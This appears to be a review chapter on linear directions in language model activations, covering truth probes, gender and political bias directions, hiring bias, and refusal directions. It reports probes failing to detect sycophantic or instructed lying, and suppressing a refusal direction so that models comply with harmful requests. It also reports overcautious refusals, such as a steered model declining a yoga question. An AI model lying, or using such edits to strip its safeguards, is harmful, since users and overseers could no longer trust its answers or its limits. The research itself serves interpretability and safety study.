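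Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information from the context. The architecture may be another reason, because each layer reads a normalised activation but adds its output to the unnormalised one. In the example, the next layer would compute the same output from (4, 3) and (5.33, 4), but that output would make up a larger share of the sum when added to the shorter vector. So after rotation, later layers could more easily overwrite both the steered feature and the rest of the context. The paper's experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

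## Truthfulness as a direction

Researchers look for a truthfulness direction by comparing whole statements or answers, because no pair of words differs only in truthfulness. The earliest experiments only read activations, and later ones also changed them.

### A search without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using true/false labels. They turned each yes-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and recorded the last token's activation, usually in the last layer. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for the "No" activations, so that a probe couldn't rely on detecting the final word.

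The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared sum is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5 for both, so the minimum term penalises this. The loss is 0.25 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0.01 for (0.9, 0.1). Burns and colleagues call the method Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS.

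The researchers tested CCS on ten datasets, with tasks ranging from classifying film reviews to common-sense reasoning. Averaged over five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels on the same activations gave 83.7%. The CCS score also depended slightly on labels, because the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true" and the researchers used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

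Burns and colleagues also trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on another. Accuracy usually stayed close to that of a probe trained on the test dataset's own questions, so the probe hadn't merely learned a quirk of one dataset. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% when they asked the model directly, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unusual rather than because the model imitated the errors.

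The main objection to CCS is that its loss is low for any feature present in only one text of each pair, such as truth or "this is the more plausible text". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes this point about the subtraction step, which removes the most prominent difference between the texts. CCS relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, but it may be something else.

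### Steering answers to TruthfulQA

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) changed activations as well as reading them. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of common misconceptions, with 5,918 answers labelled true or false. For every attention head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a linear probe on the head's output at the last token of a question and answer. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best one, for a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy.

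They then steered the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 of them in the main setting. At each generated token, they added ασθ to the head's output, where θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the steering strength. Each head's output passes through a fixed linear map into the residual stream, so this is equivalent to adding one constant vector per layer.

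The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, which stops a model from doing well by always replying "I have no comment". Li and colleagues compared several directions, each at its own best strength:

| Direction added | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Random | 31.2% | 25.8% |
| CCS | 33.4% | 26.2% |
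| Probe weights | 34.8% | 27.0% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% | 28.8% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the improvement didn't come just from disturbing the model. Steering with the difference in means produced nearly three times the gain of steering with the probe weights, as one would expect if probe vectors and steering vectors are different objects. The multiple-choice score, which measures how often the model gives a true answer the highest probability, rose by only about three points. Steering therefore changed what the model wrote much more than how it ranked a fixed list of answers.

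The effect was larger in models trained to follow instructions. The main score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna. But steering also made Alpaca worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its loss from 2.56 to 2.92. Vicuna's share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, as inferred by dividing its main score by its truthfulness score. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, putting worked examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt scored 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering and 51.4% for the two together.

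The same vectors, without retuning, raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. These gains are modest, but they make it less likely that the vectors work only on trick questions.

### Statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words

TruthfulQA answers differ in many ways besides truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used much simpler templated statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". It studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

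To find where the models represent truth, Marks and Tegmark ran the 13-billion-parameter model on two prompts that differed in one word, "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "The city of Toronto is in Canada". They copied activations one at a time from the true prompt into the false one and measured how far each copy moved the model towards answering "TRUE". Copying the activations at the statement's last word and full stop had a strong effect. They therefore trained their probes on the activation at the full stop, from layer 15 in this model.

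In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Number comparisons and translations have little in common except that they can be true or false, so this is good evidence for a shared direction. Transfer was worse in the smallest model.

For the intervention, they added a truth direction to the activations at the end of a false statement about a Spanish word, or subtracted it for a true one, and asked the model to label the statement. They scaled the direction so that adding it would give the average false statement in the training data the same probe score as the average true one. A result of 0 means the model's answers didn't change, and 1 means it labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones, or true statements "FALSE" as confidently as false ones.

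| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

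Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, gave a much less effective direction than the difference in means in the 13-billion-parameter model, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. This experiment used different data from TruthfulQA and tested true against false directly, and its result agrees with the TruthfulQA one. The rows for likely text are a control for the possibility that the probes detect how probable a text is.

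### Likelihood and common opinion

True statements are often also probable text. For affirmative statements about cities, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability the 70-billion-parameter model assigns it is 0.85. Negation reverses the relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is "France", which makes the statement false. The correlation is −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words.

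To separate truth from likelihood, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 non-factual texts that ended with either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on affirmative Spanish statements but worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tend to be false. Truth probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements worked on both kinds, so they can't be measuring likelihood alone.

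The steering evidence is less clear. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in mean activations between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 at getting the model to label false statements as true, not far below the truth direction's 0.85. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements used for the test, so a vector for "likely" might produce the same labels. Marks and Tegmark suggest this explanation but still list the result as an open question. Repeating the intervention on negated statements would be a better test, because the two vectors should have opposite effects there.

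It is harder to rule out that a probe detects common opinion rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements, so a direction for "most people believe this" would have passed all their tests, as they acknowledge. TruthfulQA helps separate the two because its false answers include popular misconceptions. A probe that detected common opinion would label many of those answers as true, yet the probe on the best attention head reached 83.3% accuracy. However, the true answers may share a sceptical tone, which the probe could have detected instead.

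### Why negation defeats some probes

The best-known objection to truth probes came from Levinstein and Herrmann, who tested a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on affirmative statements. The classifier failed when they inserted "not" into the same statements. They concluded that it had learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that truth occupies two dimensions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

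μ + τt_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for statements of that topic and form. The truth value τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and the polarity p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points the same way when a statement is affirmative and the opposite way when it is negated.

As an invented example, let t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), and measure activations from μ. The difference in means for affirmative statements then points along t_G + t_P = (1, 2), which gives these scores:

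| Statement | τ | p | τp | Activation | Dot product with (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + | + | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Italy | − | + | − | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Italy | + | − | − | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | − | − | + | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones wrongly. In general, a true negated statement gets the score

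(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

so this probe works on negated statements only if t_G is longer than t_P. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if t_P is longer, it gets the answers backwards.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem, because t_P cancels out of the difference in means and leaves 2t_G. It should also improve steering. In the example, adding the affirmative difference in means, (2, 4), to "Paris is not in France" gives (1, 6), far from the true negated statement at (1, −2). Adding 2t_G gives (1, 2), which is closer, though the second entry is still wrong. In the 13-billion-parameter model of Marks and Tegmark, including negations in the cities data raised the effect of steering with the difference in means from 0.77 to 0.85 one way and from 0.90 to 0.97 the other. Combining "larger than" with "smaller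 than" statements should help in the same way, but it reduced the effect from 0.71 to 0.26 and from 0.79 to 0.53. Nobody has explained why.

Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart. They measured how well the general direction, t_G, separates true from false statements using AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. t_G scored 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. It also worked on German sentences and on statements joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data. They found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families.

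Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that the relative strength of the two dimensions depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_P accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounts for about 33%, and by the middle layers t_G dominates. If these shares reflect squared lengths, the formula predicts reversed answers in early layers, chance accuracy around layer 12 and correct answers later. Consistent with this, Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10 but transferred well from the middle layers on. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the axes for affirmative and negated statements started out opposite, then became perpendicular and finally aligned.

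Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. This seems right, and it weakens the original objection, which applies to probes at early layers but not to every probe trained on affirmative statements.

### Harder statements and different prompts

All these statements can be checked by recalling one or two facts. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require several steps, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. They trained a probe on a similar task with only two cities, which the model can solve without counting. At layer 25, this probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version. A probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82, so the model represented the information linearly, but along a different direction.

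Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes separated true from false equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but they did so only in later layers than for facts about cities. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. The model may have failed to solve the harder equations. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers, so their results don't rule this out. The harder statements were also longer, which may have lowered the score too.

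The prompt also affects which direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new probe vectors were almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. The angle between probe vectors depends on the choice of coordinates, so accuracy is the better test. Accuracy fell sharply in some layers when they applied probes trained on the bare statements to statements with the question. But the question also raised the average AUROC of probes trained on one-operation arithmetic from 0.96 to 1.0 on simple factual statements. Asking for a judgement may cause the model to represent different kinds of truth more uniformly.

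### Falsehood and lying

A probe for factual truth may be a poor lie detector, because a speaker may believe a false statement, or may know it is false and still not be deceiving anyone. Marks and Tegmark give the example of a model that answers "Paris is in Egypt" when asked for a wrong answer, which they count as compliance.

Early evidence suggested that truth probes could generalize beyond their training data. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built from their two directions was trained only on simple factual statements, but it detected a model's lies in realistic scenarios with 94% accuracy. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained probes at layer 33 on statements that were true by definition, as matters of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or in an ethical sense, such as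 "I told the jury the correct information". Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, and on some earlier tests of deception, including one in which a model concealed insider trading.

They failed on two new kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, then repeated them with a biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But a model that took the biography as evidence could switch without lying, so some of these labels may be wrong.

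In the other test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would therefore expect falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would get every label backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked honesty in context would score near 1. A score near 0.5 matches neither, though a probe that mixed the two could produce it. Ying and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Long and colleagues in which a prompt told models to deceive, and the probes' outputs matched the answer the prompt called for instead of the truth. In that setting, a truth probe comes close to detecting what the model is about to say.

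Post-training seems to contribute to the failure on sycophancy. In the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, it was 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation between sycophantic lying and other kinds of truth may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but their comparison doesn't show which causes the other.

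### One general direction and many specific ones

Two probes trained on different datasets can transfer poorly even when a single direction works for both datasets, because each probe may have found a different direction. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, it performed well on every dataset, including both new kinds of lie. They propose that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work for all kinds of statement to ones that work for only one.

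To separate them, the researchers trained a probe on all the data, deleted its direction from the activations and trained another. The first probe's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After deleting five such directions, and others that only some datasets shared, they could still find directions that worked for one dataset and were near chance on the rest. This gives 18 perpendicular directions for statements true by definition, so calling any one of them "the truth direction" is misleading. The model doesn't necessarily use all 18, because a retrained probe can detect traces that no later layer uses.

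Other researchers had argued for separate truths on the grounds that probe vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. Ying and colleagues replaced the ordinary cosine between two probe vectors w_A and w_B with

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. That makes the 98% less surprising. If probe B classifies its own dataset almost perfectly, a probe whose scores correlate with B's must classify it well too. The result is a good reason to distrust ordinary cosines between truth probes, but it doesn't explain why some kinds of truth share a direction.

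General directions have so far been more useful for detection than for steering. Ying and colleagues added the directions they had separated to layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type. On average, the specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.05, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, since a 0.05 increase in log-odds raises the odds by only about 5%. The test favoured directions trained on factual statements, and the direction for sycophancy did even worse than the general one.

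As one explanation, Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, a researcher who wants more truthful answers should build the steering vector from the kind of statement the model will be making, not take it from a probe that detects many kinds of lies.

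## Social bias and political stance as directions

"Bias" in a language model can mean at least three things. The activations may carry information about a group, so that a probe can predict whether a résumé belongs to a man or a woman. The model may make a stereotyped association, such as linking nurses with women. Or it may make a biased decision, such as recommending one of two equally qualified applicants because of that applicant's name. Carrying information about gender isn't necessarily a fault, since a model needs it to choose between "he" and "she" for a named person. Lee and colleagues point out that some researchers study gender through pairs such as "king" and "queen", and others through how a model continues a sentence about a nurse.

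### A gender direction in word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for a gender direction in 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News. For each of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", they subtracted one word's vector from the other's. The differences weren't parallel, partly because some words have other meanings (one can "man" a station), so they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This direction, g, accounted for most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than any other principal component.

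The occupations "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end of the line between "she" and "he", and "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" were near the "he" end. An occupation's position on this line had a rank correlation of 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how gender-stereotyped it was.

To remove the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the vector of each word that isn't gendered by definition, subtracted its projection onto g, and rescaled the result to length one. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word was equally close to both. They had to centre each pair first because "male" and "female" both had positive (female) values along g, so zero didn't lie between them.

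Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the result by generating 150 analogies to "she" and "he" and asking ten crowd workers about each. The share of analogies that at least half the workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6% after the edit. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician", while the score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0. This is good evidence that the edit weakened stereotyped associations with explicitly gendered words. But there had also been indirect bias, such as "receptionist" being closer to "softball" than to "football", and they had no firm way to measure how much of it remained.

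### Recovering the bias

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that much of the gender bias remained in edited word vectors. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original vectors, leaving out words that are gendered by definition, and had a clustering algorithm sort the edited vectors into two groups without labels. The groups matched the original male/female split for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 edited vectors predicted the original side of 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

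An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first entry of a word's vector is its position along g and the second is its association with caring work. If female-stereotyped words average (1, 1) and male-stereotyped words average (−1, −1), setting the first entry to zero leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, −1). "Nurse" is now equally close to "he" and "she", but still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was non-linear, but their clustering algorithm, k-means, separates two groups with a flat boundary, so much of the remaining information was linear and lay along directions other than g.

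Some of the gender information that Gonen and Goldberg recovered was ordinary meaning rather than stereotype, since the most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding". Professions are a fairer test of bias. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the number of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606 after debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier could pick up such cues, but they measured information and associations, not decisions.

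### Removing one direction after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a linear classifier to detect gender, deletes the classifier's direction from every vector, and repeats with a new classifier until no linear classifier can detect gender. Jiang's later test of whether a network uses a feature works in much the same way.

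On GloVe word vectors, ten rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 54.4%. Deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as "she" minus "he", reduced it only to 80.7%. After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, about what guessing would give, but a classifier with a hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested a classifier's decisions, using 393,423 online biographies. The classifier assigned each person to one of 28 professions. For each profession, they compared the share of men and the share of women whom the classifier identified correctly, then combined the gaps into one score. They ran 300 rounds with activations from BERT, an earlier language model.

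| Meaning of bias | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Linear classifier's accuracy on gender, word vectors | 100% | 49.3% |
| Association | Correlation between a profession's bias and its neighbours', word vectors | 0.852 | 0.734 |
| Decision | Gap between men and women, biographies | 0.184 | 0.095 |

The method removed nearly all the linear information about gender from the word vectors, but left most of the association between neighbouring words. In the biographies, it roughly halved the gender gap in decisions and lowered accuracy on professions from 80.9% to 75.2%.

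The number of rounds the method needs is a poor measure of how many directions gender spans, which Ravfogel and colleagues concluded was "dozens to hundreds". In the two-entry example, a classifier that relies on the first entry leaves the second for another round, so the method needs two. Deleting the direction (1, 1), along which the averages differ, would move both averages to (0, 0) in one round.

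*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports this result for real word vectors. One projection along the difference in means protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection, and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less. The 35 rounds did better on a test of stereotyped associations, but the paper concludes that the extra rounds are unlikely to remove subtler forms of bias, partly because most of their effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender. Each projection also shortens the vectors, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that enough projections would reduce them to zero.

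A single projection would work for any label with two values, however many dimensions the feature occupies, so its success doesn't show that gender is one-dimensional either. Such a label has only one difference in means, and a later theorem shows that making the two means equal prevents any linear classifier from predicting the label. The 85.0% accuracy of the non-linear classifier is better evidence that gender isn't confined to a few directions.

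### Liberal and conservative perspectives

Political stance varies by degree, so researchers can test whether a direction ranks people correctly. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) used DW-NOMINATE scores, which rate US lawmakers from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on their votes. They prompted Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b to write a statement as each of 552 politicians, then trained a linear probe on each attention head's output to predict the politician's score.

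For politicians left out of training, predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached about 0.15. Non-linear probes did no better overall than linear ones. Most of the accurate heads were in layers 10 to 20 of 32.

Party membership could account for much of the 0.85 correlation. If two parties are equal in size and don't overlap on the scale, a probe that detects only party and orders each party's members at random would get a rank correlation of 0.75. Under the same assumptions, an overall correlation of 0.85 corresponds to about 0.4 within each party. The probes therefore seem to detect some differences between members of the same party, but far less precisely than the overall correlation suggests.

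The probes also predicted the slant of news outlets. When Kim and colleagues prompted the models to write as 400 outlets, the average prediction from the 32 best heads had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant. The probes were not trained on these ratings, so they had learned more than a list of lawmakers' scores.

To steer the models, Kim and colleagues added the probe weights to the most predictive attention heads at strengths (α) from −30 to 30, then prompted the models for short statements on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of each statement on a seven-point scale, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human annotators on a sample. When at least 64 heads were steered, the correlation between α and conservative slant was 0.61 for Llama, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion, and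 least reliable on free speech and trust in science. Beyond a strength of 30, the text became incoherent or incomplete.

Steering the later layers had almost no effect, even though Vicuna's most accurate probe was in layer 24. This is another case where a probe can detect a feature in layers where changing it does little. Using probe weights as the steering vector may also have limited the effect, since they did much worse than the difference in means at steering truthfulness.

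These probes measured information about the speaker the model was imitating, and the steering experiment measured the stance of the text. Neither shows whether the model would treat a liberal applicant differently from a conservative one.

### Side effects of a partisan direction

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on what politicians wrote instead of on their names, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18, the probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.715 for the difference in means. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions. But the probe also uses a single direction, and it can outperform the difference in means by discounting other features that vary between tweets, such as topic.

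Tam then steered the model along the probe direction on 150 prompts, changing the activation by 15% to 30% of its length. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of "comprehensive health insurance coverage" when steered in one direction and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered in the other. Some prompts did not produce opposing stances. For example, the model completed "Repealing Obamacare would" with criticism of repeal in both directions. Steering also changed the answers to some questions with no political content. Asked for good places to move to, the model recommended Austin and Portland when steered left and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right, but its advice on cars hardly changed.

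The most serious side effect was on factual accuracy. The steered model often supported its new position with invented quotations from real people on the same political side. At the lowest steering strength, it attributed a made-up estimate of tax increases to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman. Tam gives examples but no rate, and the published examples don't include the unsteered model's answers. Deleting the direction also produced a false byline in one case, so it isn't clear how many inventions steering caused.

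Deleting the partisan direction didn't make the model neutral either. It then completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a follow-up, gives average scores along the direction of −0.086 for Democratic tweets and 0.080 for Republican ones. Zero is almost exactly halfway between them, at least for tweets, so the lean seems unlikely to come from zero being off the political midpoint. Tam suggests that the remaining lean may lie along other directions or reappear in later layers.

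The direction seems to combine several narrower features. Tam trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and found one latent for Republican complaints about taxes, immigration enforcement and censorship, and another for Democratic messages about voting rights. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues argue that a single left–right axis can mix distinct concepts, and they learn vectors for several dimensions instead. With a single axis, a researcher who wants to change a model's position on health care may also change its position on immigration.

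### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés, changed only the name to suggest a different race or gender, and compared how often the models recommended an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

With simple prompts, the instructions kept the gap between Black and white candidates below 2 percentage points in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and culture. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "Yes" or "No". Where gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

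Asking these three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap. Gaps reappeared when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where changing the name had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision in another test.

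To edit the open models' activations, Karvonen and Marks computed a race direction and a gender direction from a separate set of synthetic decision scenarios. Each direction was the difference between the two groups' mean activations, with each entry divided by its standard deviation. At every layer and token position, they then moved the activation's projection on each direction to the midpoint between the two groups, an affine edit. In early trials, setting the projection to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

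After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black university, such as Howard, or at a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Although a college can also signal prestige or region, directions computed from explicit information about race reduced this gap too, which suggests that the model had inferred race from the college.

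A model that rejected everyone would also have no gap, but that isn't what happened. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. The cost in general ability, measured by accuracy on MMLU, depended on the model:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
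| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Karvonen and Marks suggest that the Gemma-3 models are more sensitive because their activations are unusually long.

One direction per attribute at each layer was enough for Karvonen and Marks, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues needed dozens of rounds. These results are compatible because Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove everything a linear classifier could detect, while Karvonen and Marks only had to change the information that affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks didn't try to erase the model's concepts of race and gender, so their edit could equalise interview rates while leaving stereotyped associations elsewhere in the model intact. They also tested only two racial groups and two genders, and mostly without the detailed job descriptions that real screening would use.

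## Refusal and harmfulness as directions

Refusal is easier to measure than truthfulness or bias, because a model usually either answers a request or declines it. It is also the behaviour that researchers have most often claimed is controlled by a single direction, so it is a good test of how much such a claim can mean.

### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones at each layer and template token, which gave one candidate vector for each pair. Template tokens are the fixed markers between a user's instruction and the model's reply. They kept the candidate that best controlled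 refusal on separate instructions while changing other behaviour little.

The researchers then added the vector to the activations while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. Steering made the models refuse these instructions, which they rarely did otherwise. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide the information because yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

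Yao and colleagues object that these two results concern slightly different things, because the effect of adding a vector depends on both its length and its direction, while suppression depends only on the direction. Both experiments are valid, but neither establishes the combined claim about "a single direction".

The difference in means could represent harmfulness, refusal or both, because the harmful instructions differed from the harmless ones in content and the models refused nearly all of the harmful ones. Gemma's statement that yoga is dangerous is consistent with a vector that makes requests seem harmful, but the model may instead have generated a reason for a refusal it had already begun.

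### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether other directions could also control refusal. They used gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, to search for vectors that control refusal but have little effect on answers to harmless requests. They then extended the search to cone-shaped regions of such vectors.

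To picture a two-dimensional cone, draw two arrows of length one from the same point, b₁ pointing right and b₂ pointing up. The cone contains every arrow of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂

where neither number is negative and at least one is positive. These are the arrows that point right, up or anywhere in between. The vector (3, 1) is in the cone, but (3, −1) is not, although both lie in the same plane. With N perpendicular arrows, the same rule gives an N-dimensional cone. Negative numbers are excluded because subtracting a refusal direction would weaken refusal.

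Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions increased, the least effective of these directions became much weaker, especially in smaller Qwen models. Directions at the edges of a cone tended to fail first.

A model in which refusal depends on just one direction would show the same pattern. Suppose later layers produce a refusal when g·h is large, where h is the activation and g is a unit probe vector. Adding a vector r raises g·h by g·r, so every vector with a positive dot product with g makes refusal more likely. If g = (0.71, 0.71), adding b₁ or b₂ raises g·h by 0.71, and adding any other unit vector in the cone raises it by more. In an N-dimensional cone, at least one edge raises g·h by no more than 1/√N, which is 0.45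 for five dimensions. The effect is therefore weakest at an edge, and it weakens as dimensions are added.

The arithmetic applies only roughly to the experiment, which mainly measured the effects of suppressing directions rather than adding them. The cones are still good evidence that many directions can change refusal, but not that later layers read it along many directions. They also don't show that refusal is one feature that needs several dimensions, since several one-dimensional features could also produce a cone.

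### Perpendicular but not independent

Perpendicular directions can still influence each other. Deleting one from an activation doesn't change the activation's dot product with the other at that layer, but a later layer may read the first direction and write along the second.

For example, let r = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and h = (1, 1), and suppose the next layer adds the second entry of h to the first. The activation becomes (2, 1), so its dot product with r is 2. If a researcher first removes the component of h along v, h becomes (1, 0), the layer adds 0, and the dot product with r is 1.

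Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular refusal directions can influence each other in real models. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and found that deleting either direction reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

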